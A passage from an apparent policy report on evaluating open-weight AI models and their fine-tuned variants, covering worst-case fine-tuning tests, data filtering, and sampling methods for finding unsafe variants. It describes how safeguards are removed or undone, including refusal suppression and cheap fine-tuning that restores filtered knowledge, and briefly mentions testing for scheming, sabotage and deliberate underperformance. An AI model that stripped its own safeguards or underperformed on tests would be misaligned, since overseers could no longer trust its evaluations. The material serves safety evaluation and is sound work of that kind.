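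Licences do little to fill this gap. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face and found that 61.4% had permissive open-source licences, which leave little legal room for restricting how people use or alter a model. Even if a licence did require fine-tuners to test their variants, the original developer would often have no practical way to check whether they had.

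### When companies reassess their own models

Large developers also have their own policies on when a new version needs a new assessment. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also covers Google DeepMind's models, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026).

| Company | Routine checks | What prompts a further assessment |
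|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A risk report on all its public models every three to six months | Releasing a model significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has publicly analysed |
| Google | Quick capability checks on various versions after post-training | A material gain in capability that could undermine the case for accepting the risk |
| OpenAI | A decision every six months on whether to update the reports for its most capable models | Grounds to think the case for accepting the risk no longer holds, such as a material capability gain, riskier use or a serious incident |

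None of the companies gives a number for "significantly" or "material", so each has a lot of discretion. Google's policy has the clearest protection against gradual drift, because Google compares a new version with the last one that had a full capability assessment, even if it has released others since. Google looks at the new version's origin, size and general benchmark scores, and may also run short versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities.

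Anthropic's baseline can move more easily. A public analysis of a slightly better model, for example in the document released with it, could raise the level that the next model has to exceed. The regular risk reports limit the problem because they cover every public model, whether or not it counted as significantly better. But Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together, with a justification for each grouping, so a report may not analyse each version's risks separately.

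A fixed schedule can also lead evaluators to rush. Anthropic once aimed to evaluate its models every three months and finished one round three days late. The delay gave staff time to improve their elicitation. The company then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests (Anthropic, 2026). Its current three-to-six-month schedule is for risk reports.

OpenAI lists "similarly safe or safer" status under the Code as one of three reasons not to update a report at the six-month point. The other two are that the model's capabilities haven't materially changed and that a more capable model will replace it within a month. OpenAI may also run lighter tests when it releases an updated model because, according to its earlier *Preparedness Framework* (2025), it releases models too often to rely only on slow evaluations. It therefore combines tests that scale with occasional deeper ones.

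All three policies focus mainly on gains in capability. Google might not reassess a version that was no more capable but refused fewer harmful requests, because its policy makes a capability gain a condition for a new assessment. At Anthropic, such a version wouldn't meet the test for an extra analysis of a public model, though the next risk report would cover it. OpenAI's wording is broader, since a change in a model's "risk profile" can prompt lighter tests. The Code is broader still because it includes changes in propensity. All three companies have signed it, so their own policies aren't the only check.

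### The case against inheriting safety results

A stricter position is that safety results should never pass automatically from one model to another, however small the change, so every variant counts as untested until someone tests it.

Chae and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this position. Of the 500 popular models they examined, 498 had a model card and 376 had fields about safety. But these often gave only a general warning that the model might produce harmful content, without describing a test or the conditions under which the safeguards fail. More popular models weren't better documented, since download numbers explained less than 1% of the variation in how much safety-related language the documentation contained.

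Chae and colleagues describe a "hidden heritage" problem. Many open models learn from the output of other models, through distillation or synthetic training data, and their model cards rarely disclose this in a standard way. A user can't tell whether a model's refusals come from its parent, a teacher model or its maker's own safety training. Anyone who relies on the parent's safety result may therefore be relying on a result for the wrong model. Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card that would list a model's ancestors, the source of its safety training and the results of specific tests.

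The main reply is that the Code's exemption isn't automatic. The developer has to know the reference model well, look for new risks, run new benchmarks and explain any relevant differences. Hidden heritage is much less of a problem when a company compares two of its own models, because it should know how it trained them.

A ban on inheritance would also treat all results alike, even though general knowledge scores carry over from parent to variant much more reliably than refusal scores do. And evaluators couldn't test every variant even if the rules required it. They would probably spend more time on minor updates from large companies and less on unfamiliar variants.

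The objection still holds for safeguards and for variants whose makers disclose little. A reasonable compromise would be to let capability results carry over under the Code's conditions but require a new refusal test for every fine-tuned version that uses the exemption. The developer could give the new model and the reference the same harmful requests, with the same judge and settings, and publish both results. This would cost far less than a full outside evaluation. It would also at least let outsiders know that the developer had used the exemption.

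## Testing the base model for what its variants could do

An evaluator can use the base model to test how dangerous its variants could become, instead of comparing each variant with its parent. In a worst-case fine-tuning test, the evaluator plays the attacker, builds the most capable variant they can and measures its capabilities. If even that variant is too weak to be dangerous, the others shouldn't need their own tests. This method could save a lot of work, but it covers only capability and tends to underestimate what other people could achieve.

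### The argument

Suppose someone has a budget B, which includes skill, data and time as well as money. Let R(B) be the set of variants they could make from the base model, C(v) a variant's capability in one dangerous field, and τ the level at which that capability becomes dangerous. The most capable variant they could make has a capability of:

M(B) = max C(v), over all v in R(B)

If M(B) is below τ, every variant in R(B) is below τ, so none of them needs its own test for that danger. This is true by definition, whether R(B) contains ten variants or a million. The hard part is showing that M(B) is below τ, which takes four premises:

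1. C measures the ability that matters, and τ marks the point where it becomes dangerous.
2. B is at least as large as the budget of anyone the evaluator is worried about.
3. R(B) includes every kind of alteration those people could make.
4. The evaluator's own best variant comes close to M(B).

*Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) sets a similar condition for researchers who try to delete a capability from a model. Its maximum also covers different question formats and applies to the weights at the precision people will use. Both additions make sense here too. For example, a variant that fails a multiple-choice test might still explain the answer in prose.

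Developers usually define the danger threshold in words. OpenAI's "High" level for biology, for instance, means a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) splits such definitions into criteria that evaluators can test separately. In its study, 527 non-experts wrote attack plans with a model's help, and 67 experts assessed them. Nobody carried out the plans, so the study can't show how many would have worked.

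Testing every existing Qwen derivative once at frontier prices would cost about $755 million in computing. An evaluator could run a worst-case test on each of dozens of base models for less, even if each test cost several million dollars.

The argument matters most for open-weight models, because their developer can't stop anyone from altering them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends judging an open model by what a well-resourced person could get from it through fine-tuning. Evaluators who test models as released should therefore treat an open model as dangerous at a lower score than a closed one.

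### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes the test that OpenAI ran before it released gpt-oss-120b in 2025. The researchers assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, relevant data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They made one version of the model that rarely refused requests, and others with further training in biology or hacking. They compared these with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" capability level, and in biology also with three open models.

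Most of the biology questions were harmless stand-ins for steps where a novice might get stuck, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of four tests and scored lower on the other three. It fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in procedures, even though the researchers had created training data for that skill. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, worked with OpenAI on four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than the open model DeepSeek R1-0528.

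Testing only the released version of a model can mislead evaluators. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the expert baseline of about 20%.

Fine-tuning did much less for hacking. After training on 264 practice challenges, the model scored higher on a separate professional-level set, but by less than the margin of error. In simulated networks, neither it nor o3 completed any attack without hints. The model failed mostly because it managed its time poorly, had trouble with its tools and gave up too early. The original model never refused these tasks, so refusals don't explain the low scores. OpenAI tried three other ways to raise the score, and none added more than four percentage points.

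The researchers also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That many failures would probably alert the owner of a live network, but a well-funded attacker searching public code for flaws could afford the attempts. Whether the model is below the threshold can therefore depend on how many attempts the evaluator allows.

Open models have become much better at hacking since these scores were measured, but the design is still useful, partly because outsiders examined it.

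### What the outside reviewers did

METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method of searching for the worst case but did not repeat the search itself. It saw an early draft, a description of the training data and transcripts from a trial run on another model, o4-mini. OpenAI then ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b, taking the reviewers' advice into account.

METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI says it adopted nine. METR considered six of them urgent and found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six. One recommendation led OpenAI to add training data aimed at the model's weakest biology skill, which made the test harder to pass. This is a good reason to involve outsiders before the fine-tuning starts, when they can still change it.

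The review was limited. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its public account. METR says its conclusions didn't change, but at OpenAI's request it removed a comparison with the confidential draft.

The main unresolved problem was that OpenAI did not share or explain its internal thresholds for "High" biological capability, which it told METR it had set in advance. An outsider can therefore check that the fine-tuned model scored below o3, but not how far either model was from the level OpenAI considers dangerous.

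### Later tests

Developers have since used weaker and stronger versions of this method. Thinking Machines released Inkling, a model with 975 billion weights, in July 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes internal tests, a worst-case fine-tuning study and early access for four outside organisations. FAR.AI tested for dangerous capabilities in hacking and weapons, while Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) says the tests included versions with suppressed refusals but gives no scores for them, which makes the conclusion harder to check than OpenAI's.

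*Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the developers of Apertus, a Swiss open model, also tested versions without refusals. They gave early access to a security company and two Swiss government laboratories, one of which tested for capabilities related to weapons. Removing refusals shows what a model can already do but not what it could learn from further training, so this test is weaker than OpenAI's.

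Meta left out malicious fine-tuning when it assessed Code World Model, an open model with 32 billion weights. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) explains that Meta assumed a malicious user who wasn't an expert in developing language models. This is a weak reason, because a non-expert can download a variant that an expert has made. OpenAI's researchers note that people had already published versions of many open models that don't refuse requests. Meta acknowledges that a fuller assessment would include malicious fine-tuning and plans to add it.

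Meta and OpenAI therefore assumed very different attackers, and their conclusions hold for different budgets. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), current evaluations lack detailed descriptions of possible attackers. Until evaluators agree on such descriptions, they should state the attacker's assumed budget whenever they claim that a model stays below a threshold.

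### Why the result is a lower estimate

The evaluator's best variant is one member of R(B), so apart from measurement error, its score can't be higher than M(B), though it can be much lower. A score above the threshold proves that a dangerous variant is possible, but a score below it doesn't rule one out, because the evaluator may have failed to find it.

An attacker may be better at eliciting the capability. OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that their training sets were fairly small and contained no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws. They also used basic tools and did not restore the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

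Attackers can also use data and methods that don't exist when the base model is tested. They can merge the model with a related model that someone else has trained, or train it on a stronger model's answers. Testing the base model alone can't cover these possibilities, since much of the new capability would come from outside it.

A rich developer can also increase what people with small budgets can make. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining and then publishes the weights, a case outside the scope of OpenAI's test. Anyone could then start from the start-up's model, so the cost of the retraining would no longer be a barrier to people with small budgets. R(B) therefore has to include whatever people can make from published variants as well as from the base.

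Fine-tuned variants can score much higher than earlier ones. GLM-5.3 scored 30 points higher than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench with the same base model. An evaluator who had added a seemingly generous ten points to GLM-5.2's score to allow for future fine-tuning would have underestimated GLM-5.3's score by 20. Z.ai probably has far more resources than most attackers, but once a company publishes such a model, anyone with the hardware to run it can download it and use its greater capabilities.

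A mathematical limit on the effect of fine-tuning would solve much of this. Under the EU's AI Act, a change to a high-risk system doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider planned for it in the original assessment. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that a provider with a reliable limit could therefore, in principle, assess a whole range of future fine-tuning before release, but they doubt that anyone will find such a limit soon.

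Evaluators could still measure how wrong their estimates tend to be by recording a worst-case score at release and comparing it, a year later, with the best score anyone had achieved from the same base model. No published study seems to have done this. OpenAI gained no more than four points from other hacking methods, which is some evidence that it was near the limit for its data and tools. However, one company tried all of those methods, so they may share blind spots. Giving several independent teams the same model and budget would be more informative. If their best scores differed widely, any one team's result would need a large margin for error.

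### The standard in the EU's Code

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires developers of the most capable models to draw out a model's capabilities at least as well as the attackers in their risk scenarios could. It lists fine-tuning, better prompts, more tools and more computing time as ways to do this. Developers must also try to prevent a model from deliberately underperforming on tests.

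This is a sensible standard, but it depends on which attackers the developer has in mind. For protecting unreleased weights from theft, the Code describes one group of attackers as roughly ten experienced security professionals with several months and up to €1 million. It sets no similar budget for fine-tuning. Using the same budget for both would at least make developers' tests easier to compare.

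The Code also requires a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation, later improvements in capability and safeguards that stop working. If Ĉ is the score of the evaluator's best variant and m is the margin, the condition becomes:

Ĉ + m < τ

The Code doesn't specify how large the margin m should be. If it proves too small, the developer of a closed model can restrict access. The developer of an open model can't recall the weights, so the margin has to be large enough from the start.

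### Filtering the training data

Developers can also try to lower the maximum, for example by removing dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers sometimes cite such filtering as a reason they can safely publish a model's weights.

Filtering pretraining data is harder to undo than training a model to refuse. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) is a leading study of filtering in language models. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) report in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that restoring the lost performance of a model with 6.9 billion weights took up to 305 million tokens of fine-tuning. That is orders of magnitude more than it takes to undo safeguards added after training. But they estimate that it would still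 cost less than $100 in computing with a suitable dataset.

Maiwald and colleagues ran a similar experiment on protein models, which learn patterns in the sequences of amino acids that make up proteins. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the data. Filtering out viral proteins made the models worse at tasks involving those proteins and left their performance on other proteins mostly unchanged. The effect was larger in larger models. For example, only the two largest became clearly worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins.

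Fine-tuning on the missing kind of data then restored almost all of the lost performance. Even for the largest model, this cost only $47 to $79 in compute. By the usual estimate, that was less than 0.5% of the compute used to train the model originally. Recovery cost more for larger models, which is mildly encouraging, but the largest model in the study was far smaller than Inkling or GLM-5.2.

A filter reduces M(B) only for people who can't afford to undo it. It would make almost no difference to OpenAI's hypothetical attacker, who has a seven-figure budget. It offers more protection against people who lack the data or the skill, since these cost estimates assume an attacker already has both.

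Suppressing the knowledge during training may work better. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They filtered medical text out of a model's training data and, during the same training run, also pushed the model away from predicting such text. A model with a billion weights then needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning data to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone. If the same factor applied to the language model in *Deep Ignorance*, undoing the protection would cost at most about $2,000, which is still cheap for a serious attacker.

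Partial filtering of training data may have very little effect. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which had no such reduction, once both models had stopped refusing. Removing more material can also remove useful text, because harmful passages often appear in otherwise useful documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) therefore examines filtering out individual tokens instead of whole documents.

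Thinking Machines suggests that a model that reasons well might work out what was filtered from its training data, and that dangerous knowledge may overlap too much with ordinary science to separate cleanly. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, from the Princeton research centre CITP, reports that harmful knowledge can persist inside filtered biology models and that common techniques can recover it. An evaluator should therefore fine-tune a filtered model before accepting that a dangerous capability is gone.

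### Comparing with models people can already download

A developer can try to show that a model adds little to what is already available, instead of showing that it is below a danger threshold. The reasoning is that withholding a model protects nobody if an equally capable one is free to download. OpenAI asked whether gpt-oss would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models, and found another open model at or near its level on most tests.

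Meta relied almost entirely on this comparison. Code World Model solved 10 of 40 hacking challenges with ten attempts at each, while three existing open models solved between 7 and 11. It also scored at or below their level in chemistry and biology. Meta concluded that releasing the model was unlikely to increase the risk meaningfully.

The comparison is practical for outside evaluators because they can run both models with the same tools and don't need to know a developer's secret threshold. But it is fair only if both models get the same fine-tuning. OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model, which probably made gpt-oss look riskier than it was relative to the others. Meta fine-tuned none of them, so its comparison would miss a model that was unusually easy to improve.

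The main objection is that the baseline rises with every release, so a series of small increases in risk can add up to a large one. OpenAI's researchers warn of this and recommend also considering the absolute risk. The same problem can occur when a company compares each new version only with the last one, but it is harder to prevent here because the releases come from different companies.

A single release can also raise the baseline a lot. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 21.4% for GLM-5.2, the most capable open model at hacking in June 2026. Once Kimi K3's weights were public, a developer could say that a model scoring 30% added nothing new. AISI found that leading open models were four to seven months behind the closed frontier in hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. A model that only matches its open rivals may therefore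 be close to the frontier.

Models with similar scores can also differ greatly in cost. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI put the cost at $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, based on the developers' advertised prices. At those prices, an attacker could make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the cost of one with Claude Opus 4.5, though real costs may vary. Thinking Machines accepts that matching existing models is "important but not sufficient", and it also considered whether Inkling would make harmful capabilities easier to use, for example because people can customise it or give it images and audio.

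The comparison is therefore reasonable evidence of how much risk one more release would add, but it can't show that the total risk is acceptable. A developer who relies on it should also state the absolute level of risk at which it would stop releasing weights.

The Code uses a similar comparison in its rules on theft, which don't require a developer to protect a model's weights if the model is less capable than one that anyone can already download. The comparison makes more sense here than as an excuse for releasing a model, because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. But each open release of a more capable model increases the number of models that developers needn't protect.

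### Propensities, bias and reliability

The worst-case argument works for capability because many dangerous abilities are hard to acquire. Bad tendencies are easier to produce, since almost anyone who can fine-tune a model can train it to lie, insult people or favour one group over another. The worst reachable variant of nearly every open model is therefore very bad in these respects, and an evaluator who confirms this learns nothing about the variants that people actually use.

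An upper limit on the skill of all variants doesn't measure how reliable any one of them is. A company that uses a variant to answer medical questions needs to know how often it is wrong, but the limit would be the same for a reliable variant and for one damaged by careless fine-tuning.

A worst-case test assumes that a variant's safeguards are gone, so it also can't show whether a particular variant still has them. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows why evaluators need both kinds of test. OpenAI gave SecureBio several versions of the same closed model, including one without biological safeguards. The capability results showed no clear jump over earlier models, but those results alone would not have revealed a fault in an early version. When OpenAI turned off the separate filters on that version, the model itself rarely refused requests for help in evading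 biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all such requests.

Low capability limits how much harm a bad tendency can cause. For example, a variant that can't carry out a long attack on a network won't do so by accident. But deception, bias and bad advice can do harm without any rare skill. The Code lists such tendencies separately from capabilities, and Meta also tested them separately. Meta found undesirable tendencies in Code World Model at rates similar to those of most open models, though gpt-oss-120b had much lower rates. These results apply to the model as released, and ordinary fine-tuning could change them in any variant.

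### When a result should expire

A worst-case result describes what people could do with the data, tools and models available on the day of the test. All of these improve, so the same budget buys more each year. If the cost of a given improvement halved every year, $1 million would buy in three years what costs $8 million today. Fine-tuning also requires less skill than it used to. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI coding assistants are making it easier for people without experience in computational biology to fine-tune biological models.

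Under the Code, developers must state in advance which foreseeable conditions would undermine their case for accepting a risk. Besides the six-monthly updates, they must revise their risk report if new tools or more computing power materially change what the model can do, or if better test methods suggest the original assessment was wrong.

An outside evaluator could adopt similar rules. The result for a base model would expire after six months, or sooner in any of these cases:

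- Someone publishes a variant that scores higher than the evaluator's own worst case.
- A new training method or dataset gives large gains on a similar model.
- A much stronger model becomes available for merging or as a teacher.
- Better tools substantially raise scores without any change to the weights.

Evaluators should treat the result as invalid as soon as a variant exceeds their worst-case estimate, because the estimate was then too low for at least some budget. They could watch for this by running a short capability test on prominent new variants, which would take much less work than repeating the whole study.

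When a test result goes out of date, the developer of a closed model can test again and restrict access if necessary. The developer of an open model can test again but can only warn people about the results, since copies of the model remain in circulation. A developer who publishes weights based on a worst-case test is therefore assuming that the safety margin will last for as long as the model is worth altering, even though the evidence may be reliable for only a few months.

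## Choosing which variants to test

To find out whether the variants people use still refuse harmful requests, an evaluator has to test those variants themselves, because a worst-case test of the base model can't show this. How to choose them depends on what the evaluator wants to know, such as how common a fault is, how much use involves variants that have it, or whether even one dangerous variant exists.

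A fault can be common among variants but rare among downloads. Suppose a family has 10,000 variants, of which 100 popular ones account for 99% of downloads. If only the other 9,900 have stopped refusing harmful requests, faulty variants make up 99% of the family but only 1% of downloads. One of those 9,900 might also be able to attack a company's network, even if hardly anyone has downloaded it. A random sample of variants can estimate how common the fault is, and a sample weighted by downloads can estimate exposure, but finding the one dangerous variant takes a deliberate search.

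### How common a fault is

In a simple random sample, every variant has the same chance of selection. If 15 of 300 sampled variants are faulty, the best estimate for the whole family is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 8%.

If none of the 300 is faulty, the true rate could still be above zero. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces this warning to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who also gave a simple way to calculate the upper limit. The limit is the fault rate, p, at which a clean sample of n variants would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

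(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If tests of 300 variants find no faults, the upper limit on the share of faulty variants is about 1%. Up to about 1,500 of the 151,448 Qwen derivatives that Hugging Face counted in August could therefore be faulty.

The same formula gives the number of tests needed to find a rare fault. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) works this out for harmful answers to test prompts, but the arithmetic is the same for models. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty variant, an evaluator needs to test 299 variants if 1% are faulty, 2,995 if 0.1% are, and 29,956 if 0.01% are. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts the time to install a model at ten minutes or more, so installing 3,000 models would take at least 500 machine-hours.

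A clean sample is also weaker evidence when faults are rare. Using Kaur's method, 300 clean tests are 4.5 times as likely if 0.5% of variants are faulty as if 1% are. But they are only about 1.2 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so they barely help an evaluator tell those two rates apart.

These figures assume that the test always detects the fault. If it catches only 80% of faulty variants, the limit after 300 clean tests rises from 1% to about 1.25%. Evaluators can estimate the detection rate by running the test on models they know to be faulty, which Kaur says laboratories almost never report.

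### Stratified samples

A simple random sample may contain very few of the variants that worry an evaluator most. Stratified sampling avoids this by dividing the variants into groups and sampling each group separately. Evaluators could group variants by size, by how they were made, or by signs of risk.

For example, suppose 1,000 variants in a family look suspicious and 9,000 do not. An evaluator tests 100 suspicious ones and finds 40 faulty, then tests 90 of the others and finds one faulty. Each suspicious variant in the sample represents ten in the family, and each of the others represents 100. The estimated total is therefore:

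40 × 10 + 1 × 100 = 500 faulty variants, or 5%

Without the weights, the evaluator would report 41 faults in 190 tests, or 22%, which is far too high for the whole family. The weighted estimate is still imprecise, because just one faulty variant in the larger group adds 100 to the total.

### Copies and close relatives

Variants from one family may share a fault, in which case testing many of them adds less information than testing unrelated ones. The usual correction divides the number of tests by the design effect:

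design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of variants in each group, and ρ is the correlation between their results, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. Suppose the 300 variants come in ten groups of 30, each from one family, and ρ is 0.2. The design effect is then 6.8, so the 300 tests provide about as much information as 44 independent ones, and the upper limit after a clean result rises from 1% to 6.6%.

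Kaur cautions that this is only an approximation and prefers a beta-binomial model, in which the fault rate varies from group to group. With the same numbers, that model gives a limit of about 3.3%, so the clean result is still much weaker than it first appeared.

Nobody seems to have published a value of ρ for refusals or other safety results across a model family. Laufer and colleagues found that sibling models have similar metadata, but their behaviour could still differ. The Llama variants that Han and Takahashi tested ranged from much worse to somewhat better than their parent at refusing harmful requests. An evaluator would have to estimate ρ from the test results.

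Copies are a simpler case, because ρ is close to 1. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 12,360 repositories on Hugging Face connected with the deliberate removal of safeguards. Of these, 8,164 contained compressed copies and 3,471 contained original models. A random sample of 300 repositories would include about 198 copies and 84 originals. About 44 of the copies would be of models from one account, huihui-ai.

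If 300 tests covered only ten sets of weights, each in 30 identical copies, they would count as ten independent tests, with an upper limit of 26%. Evaluators would do better to sample originals and then test a few compressed copies of each, since quantising can also change how a model behaves.

### How much use is exposed

To estimate exposure, an evaluator can make each variant's chance of selection proportional to its downloads. The share of selections that are faulty then estimates the share of downloads that go to faulty variants. If none of 300 selections is faulty, the upper limit on that share is about 1%. Making 300 selections would require far fewer than 300 tests, because the most popular variants would be selected repeatedly and the evaluator could reuse their results.

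Because downloads are so concentrated, it may be simpler to test all the most popular variants. If 50 variants account for 95% of a family's downloads, testing those 50 leaves only 5% of downloads unexamined.

Download counts are a rough measure of use, however, because repeated downloads inflate them and some counts are missing. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, could not get counts for 837 of 8,608 repositories.

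Hugging Face's numbers also leave out people who get models elsewhere. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that use or recommend models without safeguards. Of these, 43% mentioned Ollama, a program for running models that has its own model library, and only 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. The Dolphin family powered 30% of the applications, mainly because it is readily available in Ollama's library. A sample weighted by Hugging Face downloads could easily underrepresent that family.

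Even a perfect download count wouldn't show what people do with a model on their own computers.

### Searching for one dangerous variant

If only one of the 151,448 Qwen derivatives were dangerous, an evaluator choosing at random would have to test about 144,000 of them for a 95% chance of finding it. Selecting variants by risk is much more efficient. The evaluator could start with the largest variants, those trained for hacking or biology, and those whose makers advertise removing the safeguards.

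Confirming that one variant is dangerous is enough to show that dangerous variants exist. If the search finds none, the evaluator can't calculate an upper limit on how many there are, because they don't know how many dangerous variants lack the signs they looked for. For assessing capability, a worst-case fine-tuning test is often more useful than such a search because it works even if no one has published a dangerous variant yet.

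### Screening with a cheap test first

An evaluator can cover more variants by running a cheap test on all of them and a full test only on those it flags. Suppose 100 of 10,000 variants are faulty and the full test is always accurate. The cheap test costs $20 in computing per variant, close to the lowest price for a set of agent benchmarks. The full test costs $4,400, close to the typical price for a frontier model.

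With a strict threshold, the screening test flags 90% of the faulty variants and 5% of the sound ones. The evaluator then runs 585 full tests, 90 on faulty variants and 495 on sound ones. A looser threshold flags 99% of the faulty variants but also 20% of the sound ones.

| Method | Full tests | Faulty variants found | Faulty variants missed | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full test for every variant | 10,000 | 100 | 0 | $44 million |
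| Cheap test, strict threshold | 585 | 90 | 10 | $2.8 million |
| Cheap test, loose threshold | 2,079 | 99 | 1 | $9.3 million |

With the strict threshold, 85% of the flags are false alarms, so the evaluator shouldn't publish the flagged variants as a list of unsafe models. The loose threshold finds nine more faulty variants for an extra $6.6 million, or about $730,000 each. That might be worthwhile for a fault that could help someone make a weapon, but probably not for a tendency to give rude answers.

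In practice, the evaluator doesn't know how many faulty variants the cheap test missed. Fully testing 300 of the 9,415 unflagged variants would probably turn up none of the ten it missed, and a clean result would still be consistent with as many as about 90 faulty ones. Running the cheap test on 100 variants with a known fault would be more informative. If it flagged 90 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would be about 82% to 95%, so an evaluator who had found 90 faulty variants in the family could expect to have missed roughly 5 to 19. But this works only if the known faulty variants resemble the unknown ones.

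Lin and colleagues built a first stage that takes even less compute because it doesn't run the models. They used the descriptions on Hugging Face to link models and training datasets in a graph, and trained a classifier to predict which models were "uncensored", meaning that they lack effective safeguards. The links can reveal uncensored models whose descriptions don't mention safeguards. For example, one model's page didn't mention missing safeguards but listed a training dataset known to contain harmful material.

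The researchers tested the classifier on 2,436 models they had already labelled, half of them uncensored, and it was right 98.9% of the time. Keyword search was right 74.2% of the time, and a Llama model asked to judge the descriptions was right 85.4% of the time. The labels also came from descriptions, so these figures measure how well each method predicted publishers' claims about their models.

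A much larger share of the classifier's flags would also be false alarms on an ordinary set of models. Its results imply that it wrongly flagged about 1.2% of the models with safeguards. If 1% of 10,000 models were uncensored, it would correctly flag about 99 models and wrongly flag about 114.

A company that sells fine-tuning can also use the customer's training data in its first stage. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) tests an AI agent that examines the data, the base model and the fine-tuned model, then gives each job a risk score from 0 to 10. The test covered eight harmful fine-tunes and five harmless ones. Five is too few to measure the false-alarm rate well. Even if the agent had cleared all five, the true rate could be as high as 45%.

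### Surveys of published variants

Several teams have surveyed variants on Hugging Face, mostly focusing on those without safeguards. They used different definitions and selection methods, so their totals aren't comparable.

10a Labs searched for 55 keywords and collected everything from 15 prolific accounts. GPT-5 then sorted the 17,727 results and rejected 30% as irrelevant. Three accounts had made 52% of the compressed copies, while 61% of the people who removed safeguards had published only one such model. The search could exaggerate this concentration because it covered prolific accounts in full but found others by keyword. 10a Labs didn't test any of the models or measure how often GPT-5 sorted them wrongly, so its count is an estimate of how many repositories appear to involve removed safeguards.

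Sokhansanj also used keywords, including "roleplay", to find 8,608 repositories. A program ranked the models by size, with extra weight for recent releases, and chose 20 from different families. On average, these 20 complied at least partly with 80.0% of 50 unsafe requests, compared with 19.2% for five unmodified models. GPT-5 judged the answers, and its verdicts on whether the model had complied matched Sokhansanj's in 99.7% of a sample of 300.

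The gap is large enough to be convincing, but 80.0% may not be the average for all 8,608 repositories, because the program favoured large and recent models. Sokhansanj found that size made little difference to compliance, so this matters less. Nonsense and software errors also counted as refusals, so a broken variant could have looked safe.

Lin and colleagues applied their classifier to 17,104 models, most of which they found by searching for terms such as "uncensored", and it flagged 11,598. Their definition includes models that never had safeguards, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, whereas 10a Labs counted only models whose safeguards someone had removed.

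They then tested 106 models with 55 harmful requests each. They randomly chose 12 uncensored models for each of four ways of making them, including fine-tuning and merging, and added the base models of those 48. The 84 uncensored models answered 69.3% of requests without a refusal, compared with 23.1% for the 22 censored ones. The researchers confirmed that all 84 were uncensored, but had chosen only 48 of them at random. If those 48 had been a simple random sample of the 11,598 flagged models, up to about 6% of the flagged models, or 700, could still have been wrongly flagged. The results also don't show how many uncensored models the classifier missed, because the 22 censored models weren't a random sample of those it had cleared.

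These surveys are good evidence that models advertised as uncensored usually are, but they don't show how many ordinary variants have lost their refusals by accident. Han and Takahashi's study addresses that question more directly, but they selected models by the quality of their documentation. They began with about 2,700 derivatives of four base models, narrowed these to about 1,300 by keyword, and had an AI model check whether each description covered the task, training method, data and safety. They then reviewed the best-documented models by hand and kept 14 from two families, including the reference models. A variant without a description had almost no chance of being selected, and about a third of models on Hugging Face don't have one.

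Researchers can also make their own variants from common recipes instead of testing published ones. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) used records of 834,963 models to pick the five most common model families, adapter methods and training datasets for its own fine-tuning experiments. This is a sensible way to study typical training, but it can miss unusual combinations and mistakes by individual publishers.

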